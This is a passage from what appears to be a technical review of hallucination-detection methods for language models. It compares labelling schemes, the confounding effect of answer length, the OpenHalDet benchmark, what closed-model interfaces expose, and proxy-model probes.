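Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges but warn that a judge can share other biases with a detector. If the same model labels the answers and helps compute the risk scores, its mistakes can affect both. They also suggest, but didn't test, that writing style might affect both a judge's labels and a model's stated confidence. All the answers in the study were single sentences, so it can't show whether judges stay reliable on a page of text.

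### Familiar detectors under a stricter label

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) presents a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which answered about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD "as briefly as possible". The models often ignored that instruction. For Mistral on Natural Questions, ROUGE with a cut-off of 0.3 labelled only 7.8% of the answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini as the judge accepted 39.0%. These are the AUROCs on those questions when the prompt contained no example answers:

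| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, LLM judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With ROUGE labels, length beat every detector for both models. Under the judge, semantic entropy did best and lost the least for Mistral.

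The study's abstract gives the largest fall as 45.9%, which is the drop in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower figure. Divided by the starting score, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.35 to 0.08, a loss of about three quarters.

Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral is odd. Perplexity fell as Mistral's answers got longer (a correlation of −0.42), so ROUGE's bias against long answers should have lowered the AUROC. None of the AUROCs in the study is below 0.5, even for very weak detectors, so the researchers may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. If so, the detector that scored 0.852 treats low perplexity as a sign of hallucination.

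EigenScore, which measures how scattered the internal vectors of several sampled answers are, had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Semantic entropy had weaker correlations, 0.44 and 0.63. A high correlation doesn't prove that a detector measures only length, but for Mistral, EigenScore was barely better than length alone, with an average AUROC under the judge of 0.66 against 0.64. For Llama, the figures were 0.69 and 0.64.

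In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which makes an answer longer without adding information. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.85 to 0.94 after one repetition and to 0.96 after four. The results table doesn't name the detector. Repetition can change an answer's label. Under the formula for one-word keys, "She was born in 1871" scores 0.33, but writing it twice lowers the score to 2/11, or 0.18, which changes the true answer's label to "wrong".

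The study's comparison with human labels is weaker than the one by Santilli and colleagues. Three annotators judged each of 200 Mistral answers, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o-mini's far better than ROUGE's. But the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often either is wrong on ordinary answers.

### Is length itself a sign of error?

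The two studies agree about ROUGE but seem to disagree about length. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length ranked last under LLM judges. *The Illusion of Progress* describes length as competitive under a judge, sometimes with semantic entropy. The choice of model and questions can't fully explain this difference, since both studies used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the same version of Mistral-7B.

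One possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, contrary to the definition in the first section. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "1871", so a length score would flag it, which would count as a correct detection.

The published counts put a limit on this effect. If r is the share of refusals among the answers labelled wrong, the AUROC is a weighted average:

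AUROC = r × (AUROC for refusals) + (1 − r) × (AUROC for other errors)

The AUROC for refusals can't exceed 1, which would mean that every refusal was longer than every correct answer. Assuming this extreme gives the lowest AUROC that length could have for the remaining errors. The table applies it to the results with five example answers in the prompt:

| Model and questions | Refusals among errors | AUROC of length | Lowest possible without refusals |
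|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 27% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 27% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 8% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 5% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 7% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Refusals could explain much of the result for Llama on two of the three question sets, but they can't explain it for Mistral, because length worked best there on the questions with almost no refusals.

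The two papers also measured length differently. Santilli and colleagues used the length of the one answer being judged. *The Illusion of Progress* used, in addition, the average length of ten sampled answers and the standard deviation of their lengths. For Llama, with examples in the prompt, the length of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.67, while the standard deviation reached 0.75. The standard deviation is a crude consistency check, because lengths vary when some samples contain only "1871" and others give a long explanation. It requires as much sampling as semantic entropy, and for Mistral it performed worse than the length of one answer.

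Length also looks more competitive against weak detectors, and several of the detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* were weak. The length of a single answer scored below semantic entropy in all 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The average length of ten samples beat semantic entropy only once and tied with it once. So length can carry some information and still rank last against strong detectors.

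The prompts may explain part of what remains. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably makes true and false answers closer in length. If the prompt asks for the shortest possible answer, a model can reply with one word when it has the answer but may add an explanation when it is uncertain. Nobody has tested this by changing only the prompt.

Newer results by Agnimo and colleagues suggest that length is a weak sign of error on short answers once refusals are excluded. They used an LLM to judge answers to short questions about Wikipedia pages, and the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.59 for Llama-2-13B. In a separate test with questions about things that don't exist, where a refusal is the right response, it reached 0.87 because longer answers tended to accept the false premise. A length score can therefore look weak or excellent depending on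 what researchers count as an error.

### Comparing answers of similar length

On RAGTruth, answer length does predict error. Llama-2-13B's hallucination rate rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest fifth. The rise can't be due to ROUGE, because people labeled the answers.

A whole answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one marked passage, and a longer answer has more opportunities for error. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate, making an answer six times as long raises its chance of containing one from 27% to 85% (1 − 0.73⁶ ≈ 0.85). The increase doesn't by itself show that the model becomes less accurate as it writes.

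Detectors whose scores grow with length benefit from this pattern. Over all of Llama-2-13B's answers, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.63, while perplexity had 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Both use the same token probabilities, but perplexity averages over the tokens and so loses the advantage.

Agnimo and colleagues also measured AUROC separately within each fifth, where the answers are similar in length. Length itself then fell close to guessing, with averages of 0.54 to 0.57. The detectors did not all follow:

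| Detector | Mistral-7B, within each fifth | Llama-2-13B, within each fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability | 0.64–0.75 | near or below 0.5 |
| AttentionScore | no clear trend with length | from 0.50 to 0.77, improving with length |

For Llama-2-13B, most of sequence probability's 0.63 seems to come from separating long answers from short ones. For Mistral, the same method found errors among answers of similar length. AttentionScore, which sums a quantity from the model's attention patterns over the tokens, correlates with length, but for Llama it worked well among the longer answers. The researchers found no consistent dependence on length across detectors and models, and conclude that length can't explain the performance of all of them.

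Each group contains only about 390 answers and still has some variation in length. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers about a passage and descriptions of data. If one of these tasks produces most of the long answers, comparing the shortest and longest fifths also partly compares different tasks.

The same check was impossible on the study's long factual texts about Wikipedia topics, because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens and more than 99% of Llama-2-13B's answers reached the cap. Length had an AUROC of 0.50 on these texts, no better than chance. Capping answers removes the distortion, but it also makes it impossible to learn how a detector's accuracy changes with length.

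### Scoring texts, claims or tokens

An answer's length can help predict whether it contains a false claim without helping to predict which claims are false. Suppose a model gets 95% of its claims right at every length, and half of its answers have 5 claims and the other half 35. If one false claim makes an answer false, 23% of the short answers and 83% of the long ones are false. Using the number of claims as the detector score then gives an AUROC of 0.80 for whole answers. For individual claims, the same score gives an AUROC of 0.5, because a claim in a long answer is no more likely to be false than one in a short answer.

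A detector that combines claim scores can gain the same advantage. For instance, if it uses the highest claim risk score as the score for the whole text, texts with more claims tend to score higher. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.80 on whole texts and still be unable to find the false claim, as Belikova and Rykov's warning about larger units implies.

The choice of unit can also change which detector looks best. RAGTruth distinguishes statements that contradict the supplied text from those the text merely doesn't support. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 45 detectors on each kind of error. When an answer counted as wrong if it contained any such statement, the two rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.92 across the three models. When the researchers instead measured the share of tokens inside such statements, the correlations were negative, from −0.12 to −0.56, and no detector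 was among the five best for both kinds of error.

These figures use the same measure as Vashurin and colleagues, which is based on discarding the riskiest answers first. A simpler measure, the correlation between risk scores and the share of bad tokens, was positive, so the reversal partly depends on the measure used. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a detector for marking passages based on whole-answer results.

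### What to hold fixed

The usual comparison between trivia questions and long texts isn't a fair test of length, because other things change too. When Obeso and colleagues compared TriviaQA with LongFact, for example, the questions and labels also differed.

A better test would ask one model for the same facts in short and long answers. It could ask for Ilse Marrow's birth year alone, then for a biography that includes the year, and do the same for several hundred other people. The detector would score the year in both answers, and the same judge would compare it with the same answer key without seeing the rest of the biography. People would check a sample of the judge's labels at each length. Refusals would be counted separately.

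The model may write 1871 in the short answer and 1874 in the biography. If the researchers kept only the people for whom it gives the same year in both, the errors would also be fixed, so any change in AUROC would come from how the detector responds to the surrounding text. But this would leave out mistakes that the model makes only in long answers, which users also need to know about. The researchers would have to report those mistakes separately, along with the AUROC from scoring the same answers by length alone and the detector's AUROC within narrow bands of length.

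## How much a detector gains from access to the model

Published results for different levels of access, like those for different answer lengths, are hard to compare because they come from different models, questions and labels. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, so scores from two benchmarks seldom show which detector is better. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, avoids most of these differences by running 16 detectors on the same answers with the same labels.

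The study's 17 datasets cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, computer programs and calls to software tools, among other tasks. The main tests use four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. A smaller test runs Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions. They trained the detectors that need training on 60% of the answers in each dataset and tested all detectors on the same 20%.

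### Results for one model

These are the AUROCs of some of the detectors for Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for question answering are averages over eight datasets, those for mathematics are averages over two, and those for summaries come from one. PRISM and MIND are probes, like SAPLMA. PRISM adds a prompt to guide the hidden states it reads.

| Access | Detector | Question answering | One-sentence summaries | Mathematics |
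|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Text-only | SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability | Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Probability | P(True) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Probability | Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Internal | EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Internal | SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Internal | MIND | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
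| Internal | PRISM | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The best probe beats perplexity by 0.06 on question answering. On summaries it leads by only 0.03, which could be chance. The summary test for Llama-3.2-3B, the only model with published confidence intervals, had 200 answers and a margin of error of about 0.08. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70 on that model's summaries, higher than any probe.

Nearly every detector in the table does better on mathematics than on summaries, even though the summaries are one sentence long and the mathematics answers are step-by-step solutions, so length doesn't explain why summaries are so hard. Whether a solution is right depends mainly on its final result, but a summary can be faithful without resembling the reference summary, so some summaries are probably labelled incorrectly.

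Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly here, given the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for short answers. OpenHalDet uses five samples instead of ten and weights them by their probabilities, and its description mentions no correction for length. If two answers with different meanings have log-probabilities of −20 and −25, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. The entropy is then 0.04, compared with 0.69 if the two answers counted equally. The log-probabilities of long solutions can differ by that much, which may be why semantic entropy is close to guessing on mathematics. SelfCheckGPT compares the same five samples without weighting them and scores 0.81.

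### Strong probes, weak averages

For each of the four models, the detector with the best average score over all 17 datasets is a probe. But when Li and colleagues average the detectors within each access group, the groups barely differ. For Llama-3.2-3B, the averages are 0.661 for text-only access, 0.665 for probability access and 0.659 for internal access.

Both results hold because the internal group contains the worst detectors as well as the best. For this model, MIND scores 0.75, while CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates contrasting pairs of statements, scores 0.57. A group average is the score a user could expect from a detector chosen at random from the group. It shows that reading the hidden states isn't enough to make a detector good, but it is a poor measure of how much internal access helps someone who picks a good method.

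### Detectors without training

The probes also had labelled answers from the same dataset, which the text-only and probability detectors lacked. Five of the eight internal detectors in OpenHalDet train directly on the correctness labels. These five include MIND and the semantic entropy probe, although the paper's summary table lists neither as trained on these labels.

Two more internal detectors use the labels less directly. CCS needs them to decide which end of its scale means "false", and HaloScope, which looks for hallucinations in a simplified version of the hidden states, uses them to choose its settings. EigenScore is the only internal detector that needs no training, so it is the only one that can be compared fairly with the eight text-only and probability detectors, which also need none.

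The table gives the best average AUROC over all 17 datasets for each kind of detector:

| Model | Text-only, untrained | Probability, untrained | Internal, untrained (EigenScore) | Internal, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

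Access to a model's internals did not improve untrained detectors for any of the models. This finding comes from a single method, EigenScore, which OpenHalDet ran on averaged hidden states from the last layer, so a better untrained method may well exist.

Token probabilities made almost no difference for the Llama models but added 0.08 to 0.09 for the Qwen models. The best probability detector for both Qwen models was P(True). Some of its gain may come from extra writing rather than from access, because OpenHalDet's version lets the model write an evaluation before its verdict. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, this took an average of 68 tokens, compared with 3 for stated confidence. With perplexity instead of P(True), the gain from probability access shrinks to 0.02 for Qwen3-8B and 0.06 for Qwen3-14B.

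An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), also found little benefit from token probabilities when the user can draw samples. It tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Each answer was scored from text alone, by comparing it with 15 further samples, and from its average and lowest token probabilities. On all six datasets, the best text-only score had a higher F1 for identifying correct answers than the probability scores, by 0.01 to 0.07.

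The comparison somewhat favours the text-only side, because its result is the best of six scores and the probability side's is the best of two. It also used three times as many samples as OpenHalDet. Both the model and the questions are old, but the result agrees with OpenHalDet's for the Llama models.

### How much depends on the labels

In OpenHalDet, the best trained probe beats the best untrained detector by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model. That lead reflects both internal access and training, and the benchmark can't separate their effects because it includes no trained detector with less access.

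The labels clearly matter. For Llama-3.2-3B, the size of the test sets implies about 5,900 training answers for TriviaQA and 420 for the SVAMP mathematics problems. In a separate test of running costs, Li and colleagues used at most 100 answers per dataset, which leaves about 60 for training. The AUROCs in that test differ from the main results for the same four datasets, so they apparently come from the small runs:

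| Detector | Main test | Test with up to 100 answers per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| MIND | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.77 |

These figures are very noisy because each dataset has about 20 test answers, and perplexity's rise is presumably luck. Still, a probe with so few examples could easily be a worse choice than perplexity.

The labels also have to come from questions similar to those the detector will be used on. Yao and colleagues found that SAPLMA's score on biomedical questions fell by roughly 0.2 when they trained it on other factual questions. A drop of that size would be larger than the probes' lead in OpenHalDet, where training and test answers come from the same dataset.

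Other probes work better on new sets of questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models' hidden states after a trivia question but before the answer began. For models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes beat stated confidence and other detectors without internal access, even on different sets of knowledge questions. Like other probes that use only the question, they can't assess a particular answer.

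### Adding hidden states to a trained detector

A fairer test of internal access gives the labels to both sides. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this by training a detector on everything they could get without hidden states: the question, the text and form of the answer, its token probabilities, and agreement among samples. They then added the score of a probe and measured the change:

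gain = AUROC(other information + hidden states) − AUROC(other information)

They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model receives the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to recall its catalogue number. The other consists of multiple-choice questions. These are the gains:

| Model | Recalling catalogue numbers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002 | 0.029 |
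| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.060 |

The probes detected errors better in the first task than in the second, but they added less to the combined detector. An answer in the first task counted as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that doesn't exist. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so a detector could learn which ones were fake. For Qwen, a detector using only the number reached an AUROC of 0.98, so adding the hidden states could improve it very little.

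The multiple-choice result is better evidence about internal access. When Li, Ma and Wang also gave the detector the full text of the model's response, the gain for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). So the hidden states contained some information that the trained detector couldn't get elsewhere, but comparing the probe with a weak baseline would have made internal access look much more valuable. The study covers one subject and only short answers, so the gain could differ on a biography.

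A detector can be trained without access to the model's hidden states. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained on a model's responses to follow-up questions often matched or beat classifiers that read the hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites related work in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes built for one model. Both findings suggest that a good part of the probes' advantage comes from training on labels.

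Labels don't always help, though. Bouchard and Chauhan used graded answers to tune a weighted average of their text-only, probability and judge scores. On F1, the average beat the best single score on only one of the six datasets and tied with it on two. This comparison favors the single score, since a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose, but the weighted average still shows no large gain from training.

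### Where internal access helps most

The probes' lead varies much more between tasks than between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are the best AUROCs in OpenHalDet at each level of access:

| Task | Text-only | Probability | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that people often get wrong | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SQuAD, including questions the passage can't answer | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
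| Calls to software tools | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

On TriviaQA, a detector that uses only sampled text can do as well as a trained probe. When a model gets a trivia question wrong, its samples often disagree, which SelfCheckGPT can detect. On TruthfulQA, a model can repeat a misconception with high probability, and detectors based on the model's probabilities do poorly. Probes do better there, possibly because their training data includes the model's confident errors on these questions.

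Detectors with access to the model have a large lead on tool calls, but it might depend on patterns specific to the dataset. A probe trained on calls to the same kinds of tools can learn which requests tend to go wrong.

The gain from access also varies by dataset for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe was best on all seven datasets that Li and colleagues tested, but on three of them, including TriviaQA, it led the best detector with less access by about 0.01 or less. The lead was 0.13 on SQuAD and 0.10 on TruthfulQA.

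*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. For hallucinations that come from language patterns, internal methods beat token probabilities by 0.12 to 0.24 in area under the precision-recall curve. For hallucinations that depend on the image, the best probability method matched the best internal method.

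### Weaknesses in the benchmark

OpenHalDet gives each answer one label, so its results don't show whether a detector can find the false claim in a biography. GPT-4o-mini assigned all the labels, and any mistakes it shares with a detector would raise that detector's score. The tests also can't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks with longer answers differ from the others in subject, prompt and type of error.

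Other experimental choices may lower some detectors' scores. By default, the internal detectors average hidden states over the whole answer, which can hide a signal that appears at only one name or number. Methods that compare answers had five samples. Li and colleagues used a single random seed, and their confidence intervals reflect only variation in which answers were tested. The intervals are wide for small datasets. On HumanEval, a set of 33 programming answers, SAPLMA's AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B is 0.78, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.94.

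Like Orgad and colleagues, Li and colleagues reversed the scores of any detector that ranked the test answers the wrong way round. This makes poor detectors look better and narrows the gaps between detectors with different levels of access to the model. A user without labels wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

Some of the results aren't independent. HaloScope has identical AUROCs for the two smaller Llama models on nine datasets, probably because of a copying error. For Qwen3-8B, an entropy score that should use sampled answers matches perplexity exactly on 13 datasets. The software uses the original answer's probabilities when the samples' probabilities are missing, so it may have measured perplexity twice. These errors affect the group averages more than the comparison of the best detectors.

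### What each kind of evidence costs

A detector's running cost depends mainly on whether the model has to write more text. Li and colleagues measured this for Llama-3.2-3B on four datasets:

| Source of evidence | Detectors | Extra requests per answer | Extra tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | Perplexity, most probes | 0 | 0 |
| A confidence score | Stated confidence | 1 | 3 |
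| A written evaluation | P(True) | 1 | 68 |
| Five more answers | SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, EigenScore | 5 | 224 |

Detectors that generate no extra tokens still require computation. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds for up to 100 answers, while MIND took 84 seconds, nearly all of it to prepare the hidden states. Most of the detectors that sample answers took between 434 and 444 seconds. SAR also samples answers but took only 5.1 seconds, presumably because the software reused stored samples, so the token counts give a fairer comparison than the times.

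More access can therefore save money even where it doesn't improve detection. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend using token probabilities where the interface provides them, because they add no delay or generation cost. The savings grow with answer length. The sampled answers in OpenHalDet's cost test averaged about 45 tokens, but five samples of a 500-token page would take 2,500 tokens. A probe would still need no extra generated text, but it would first require paying for labels, which cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70 per long answer.

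## Detecting hallucinations in closed models

Users of an open-weight model can choose between training a probe and drawing samples based on the resources each requires. The provider of a closed model limits that choice by deciding what the interface returns. OpenAI's newest reasoning models return little beyond the text of the answer, so an outsider who wants to check it has to question the model again or have another model read the text.

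### What the interfaces return

OpenAI has offered token probabilities for some models for years. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), users could request the log-probability of each output token and of up to five likely alternatives. OpenAI later raised the limit to 20 alternatives. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting 20 alternatives worked with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the interface, still listed token probabilities as an option in September 2026.

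OpenAI's most capable models don't provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, users can request token probabilities or set the temperature only if they switch reasoning off. They can do so in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore never return token probabilities. Users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, so the same limit presumably applies to them.

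LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, has a setting for Google's interface that returns the log-probabilities of 1 to 20 candidate tokens at each step, though some Gemini models may not support it. Access can also differ between companies at any one time. Bouchard and Chauhan got token probabilities from Gemini 1.0 Pro but not from the version of GPT-3.5 they used. For Anthropic's Claude models, it is safest to assume text-only access unless the documentation for a particular model lists more.

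Outsiders also can't read the full reasoning that these models write before they answer. The blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes experiments with OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, which both return the reasoning as encrypted blocks. A user could send an unaltered block back to the model, even from a different account, but any change to it caused an error. OpenAI also offers summaries of the reasoning, though o3 sometimes omits them, according to a reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*.

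OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries of its models' reasoning. OpenAI is more specific in its advice to developers who run its open-weight gpt-oss models, which expose their raw reasoning. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says developers shouldn't show this reasoning to end users because it can contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer didn't mean to share. *Using GPT-6* gives no reason for withholding token probabilities.

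### How hidden reasoning affects detection

Losing token probabilities may matter less for a reasoning model than it seems. Suppose a model reasons its way to 1874 as Ilse Marrow's birth year in 60% of its attempts and to 1871 in the other 40%. Each time, it then writes the year it has settled on with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning r that the model might follow:

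P(1874 | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(1874 | r, question)

This comes to about 0.60, but the tokens of the visible answer would have a probability of 0.99 every time, so neither perplexity nor the lowest token probability would reveal the uncertainty. Sampling more answers can reveal it, because the model reasons again from the start for each one.

The new samples have to leave out the old reasoning. If a user sent the encrypted block back with each request, the model would probably reach the same conclusion each time. For self-evaluation, however, a model might judge its answer better if it can see how it got there. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can use reasoning from earlier turns by default, so a follow-up question about 1874 could draw on the original reasoning. The model might then take account of a doubt in that reasoning, or it might only repeat its first conclusion.

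Hidden reasoning also makes sampling more expensive. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If the model uses 2,000 to answer with Marrow's birth year, checking that one-line answer with ten more samples takes over 20,000. A user could lower the reasoning effort for the samples, but the sampled answers might then disagree on questions the model would get right with more reasoning.

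A user who can't control the temperature can't draw the main answer at 0.1 and the samples at 1.0, as Farquhar and colleagues did. The main answer is then also a random draw, and could be 1869, which only one of the ten samples gave in the earlier example. Semantic entropy wouldn't show that this answer is unusual, because it scores the question, but the share of samples that agree with the answer, 0.1, would show it. Comparing the samples with the main answer is therefore better than comparing them only with one another.

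### Which detectors remain

The table shows which detectors from the earlier sections an outsider can use. Only the provider can run all of them in full.

| Detector | Text only | Text and token probabilities | On long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Weaker; one request per claim or sentence |
| P(True) | Weakened: the model writes a number | Yes | Weaker; one request per claim or sentence |
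| Perplexity, sequence probability, lowest token probability | No | Yes | Weakened by length or dilution |
| Next-token entropy | No | Weakened: covers at most 20 tokens | Weakened: many true continuations raise it |
| Claim-conditioned probability | No | Yes, with ten alternatives | Weak in the tests so far |
| HALT | No | Yes, after training | Scores the whole text only |
| Semantic entropy | Slightly weakened: counts samples | Yes | Needs a question for each claim |
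| SelfCheckGPT, claim-response entailment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with several full-length samples |
| Probes, EigenScore | No | No | Only with a proxy's hidden states |

For the three models that let users switch off reasoning, including GPT-6.1 Terra, the third column applies only to answers written without reasoning. Those answers may differ from the ones the model gives after reasoning, and may contain more errors.

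The limit of 20 alternatives affects the detectors differently. HALT needs the chosen token and 19 leading alternatives, so the limit gives it almost exactly what it needs. Next-token entropy should cover the whole vocabulary. In the earlier example with 27 candidate years, the full entropy was 1.89. Counting only the 20 most likely tokens gives 1.56, and counting only the five that OpenAI offered in 2023 would give 0.87. Using 20 alternatives might change the order of the scores little, but a cut-off chosen for the full entropy would be too high.

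Text alone can be enough to filter short answers. On one set of factual questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 28% to 63% when Bouchard and Chauhan kept only the answers that scored above 0.6 on their best text-only measure. These figures don't show how many correct answers the filter discarded.

### Asking a second model

A user can also ask a closed model whether an answer is right. Bouchard and Chauhan had both the model that wrote the answer and a different model label each answer correct (1), incorrect (0) or uncertain (0.5). On Gemini's answers, the better judge for each of the six datasets had an F1 0.06 to 0.29 lower than the best sampling score. The different model was the better judge on only three of the datasets.

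Current models are probably much better judges, because Meyer and colleagues found high AUROCs when newer models rated their own trivia answers. Having only three possible scores also produces many ties. A user who wants finer scores could ask GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning off, whether Astra's answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to "True" as the score. That score would depend on Terra's knowledge of the subject and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

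A second model adds more when the first model's samples agree than when they disagree, because disagreement is already a warning. Tan and colleagues found that the errors one model repeats every time are often specific to that model, so a second model can catch them. Consulting the second model only when the samples disagree would save money but lose this benefit.

Checking answers with a second model also brings false alarms. Suppose the first model's samples agree on 700 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those 700 answers are wrong. If the second model disagrees with 45 of the wrong answers and 10% of the 650 right ones, it raises 110 alarms, of which 41% flag real errors. Without the second model, the detector would have missed all 50 errors.

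### Having an open-weight model read the text

A proxy model is an open-weight model that processes text generated by another model, so that a detector can use the proxy's token probabilities or hidden states in place of the other model's. Processing the whole answer takes extra computation, but the proxy doesn't have to generate any text.

Yeh and colleagues had other models read biographies written by ChatGPT, and those models' token probabilities were a weak signal of hallucination. Another model's hidden states work better. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five open-weight models on that model's own labelled answers, then tested each probe on long answers by the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result when a model read its own text. Since LoRA probes scored about 0.87 to 0.90 on their own models' text, a probe on another model's text should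 reach roughly 0.83 to 0.88. Perplexity and entropy scored only 0.71 to 0.76 on the same kind of text, even though they used probabilities from the model that wrote it.

Probes on larger models did better, whichever model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues note that larger models also get larger adapters, which could explain part of this. Every probe did worse on text written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a smaller proxy may lack the knowledge to recognize some of the true statements a larger model makes.

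None of the five models that generated the text was closed, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. If the trend continues, a proxy will do worse on text from a frontier model than it did in these tests.

A user may not need to label many of the closed model's answers to train the probe. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B using labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers. The user could therefore start with Obeso and colleagues' published dataset, but would still need some labelled answers from the closed model to measure the probe's accuracy and choose a cut-off.

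Obeso and colleagues take the small losses between models as evidence that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that models share. Another possible explanation is that models trained on similar text lack information about the same subjects. Testing the probes on facts that only the model that wrote the answer was trained on would help distinguish these explanations.

### Reading an answer together with its source

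A proxy model can check an answer more easily if it has a source text to compare it with. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) gave seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a source document, a question and an answer. They computed 18 kinds of signal from each model as it processed the text, such as how much of its attention went to the source, and trained a combination of classifiers on them. The full data contained 72,135 samples from five datasets.

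On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each of the seven readers was between 0.814 and 0.837, a narrow range for models that differ 18-fold in size. One likely reason is that checking an answer against a document requires less knowledge than checking it from memory. If the source gives Marrow's birth year as 1871 and the answer gives 1874, a small model may notice the conflict without having read about her. In the cross-model test by Obeso and colleagues, where the readers had no source, the larger ones did better.

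The study therefore measures whether a source supports an answer, and its results don't carry over to answers from memory. Several other details also make it weaker than it looks:

- One of the 18 signals is the score of an existing hallucination detector, so not all of the performance comes from reading hidden states and attention patterns.
- Singh and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.849 for answers by GPT-4, but their processed data didn't record which model wrote each answer. They divided the test answers into artificial groups instead, so the figure doesn't measure performance on GPT-4.
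- On a collection of data that they hadn't used for training, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true and on false items) was 5.1 to 7.9 points lower than that of MiniCheck-FT5, an existing model for checking text against a source.

Singh and colleagues attribute the last result to source length. They had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters, while the new ones averaged around 3,000. They expect longer training documents to close most of the gap, but haven't shown this.

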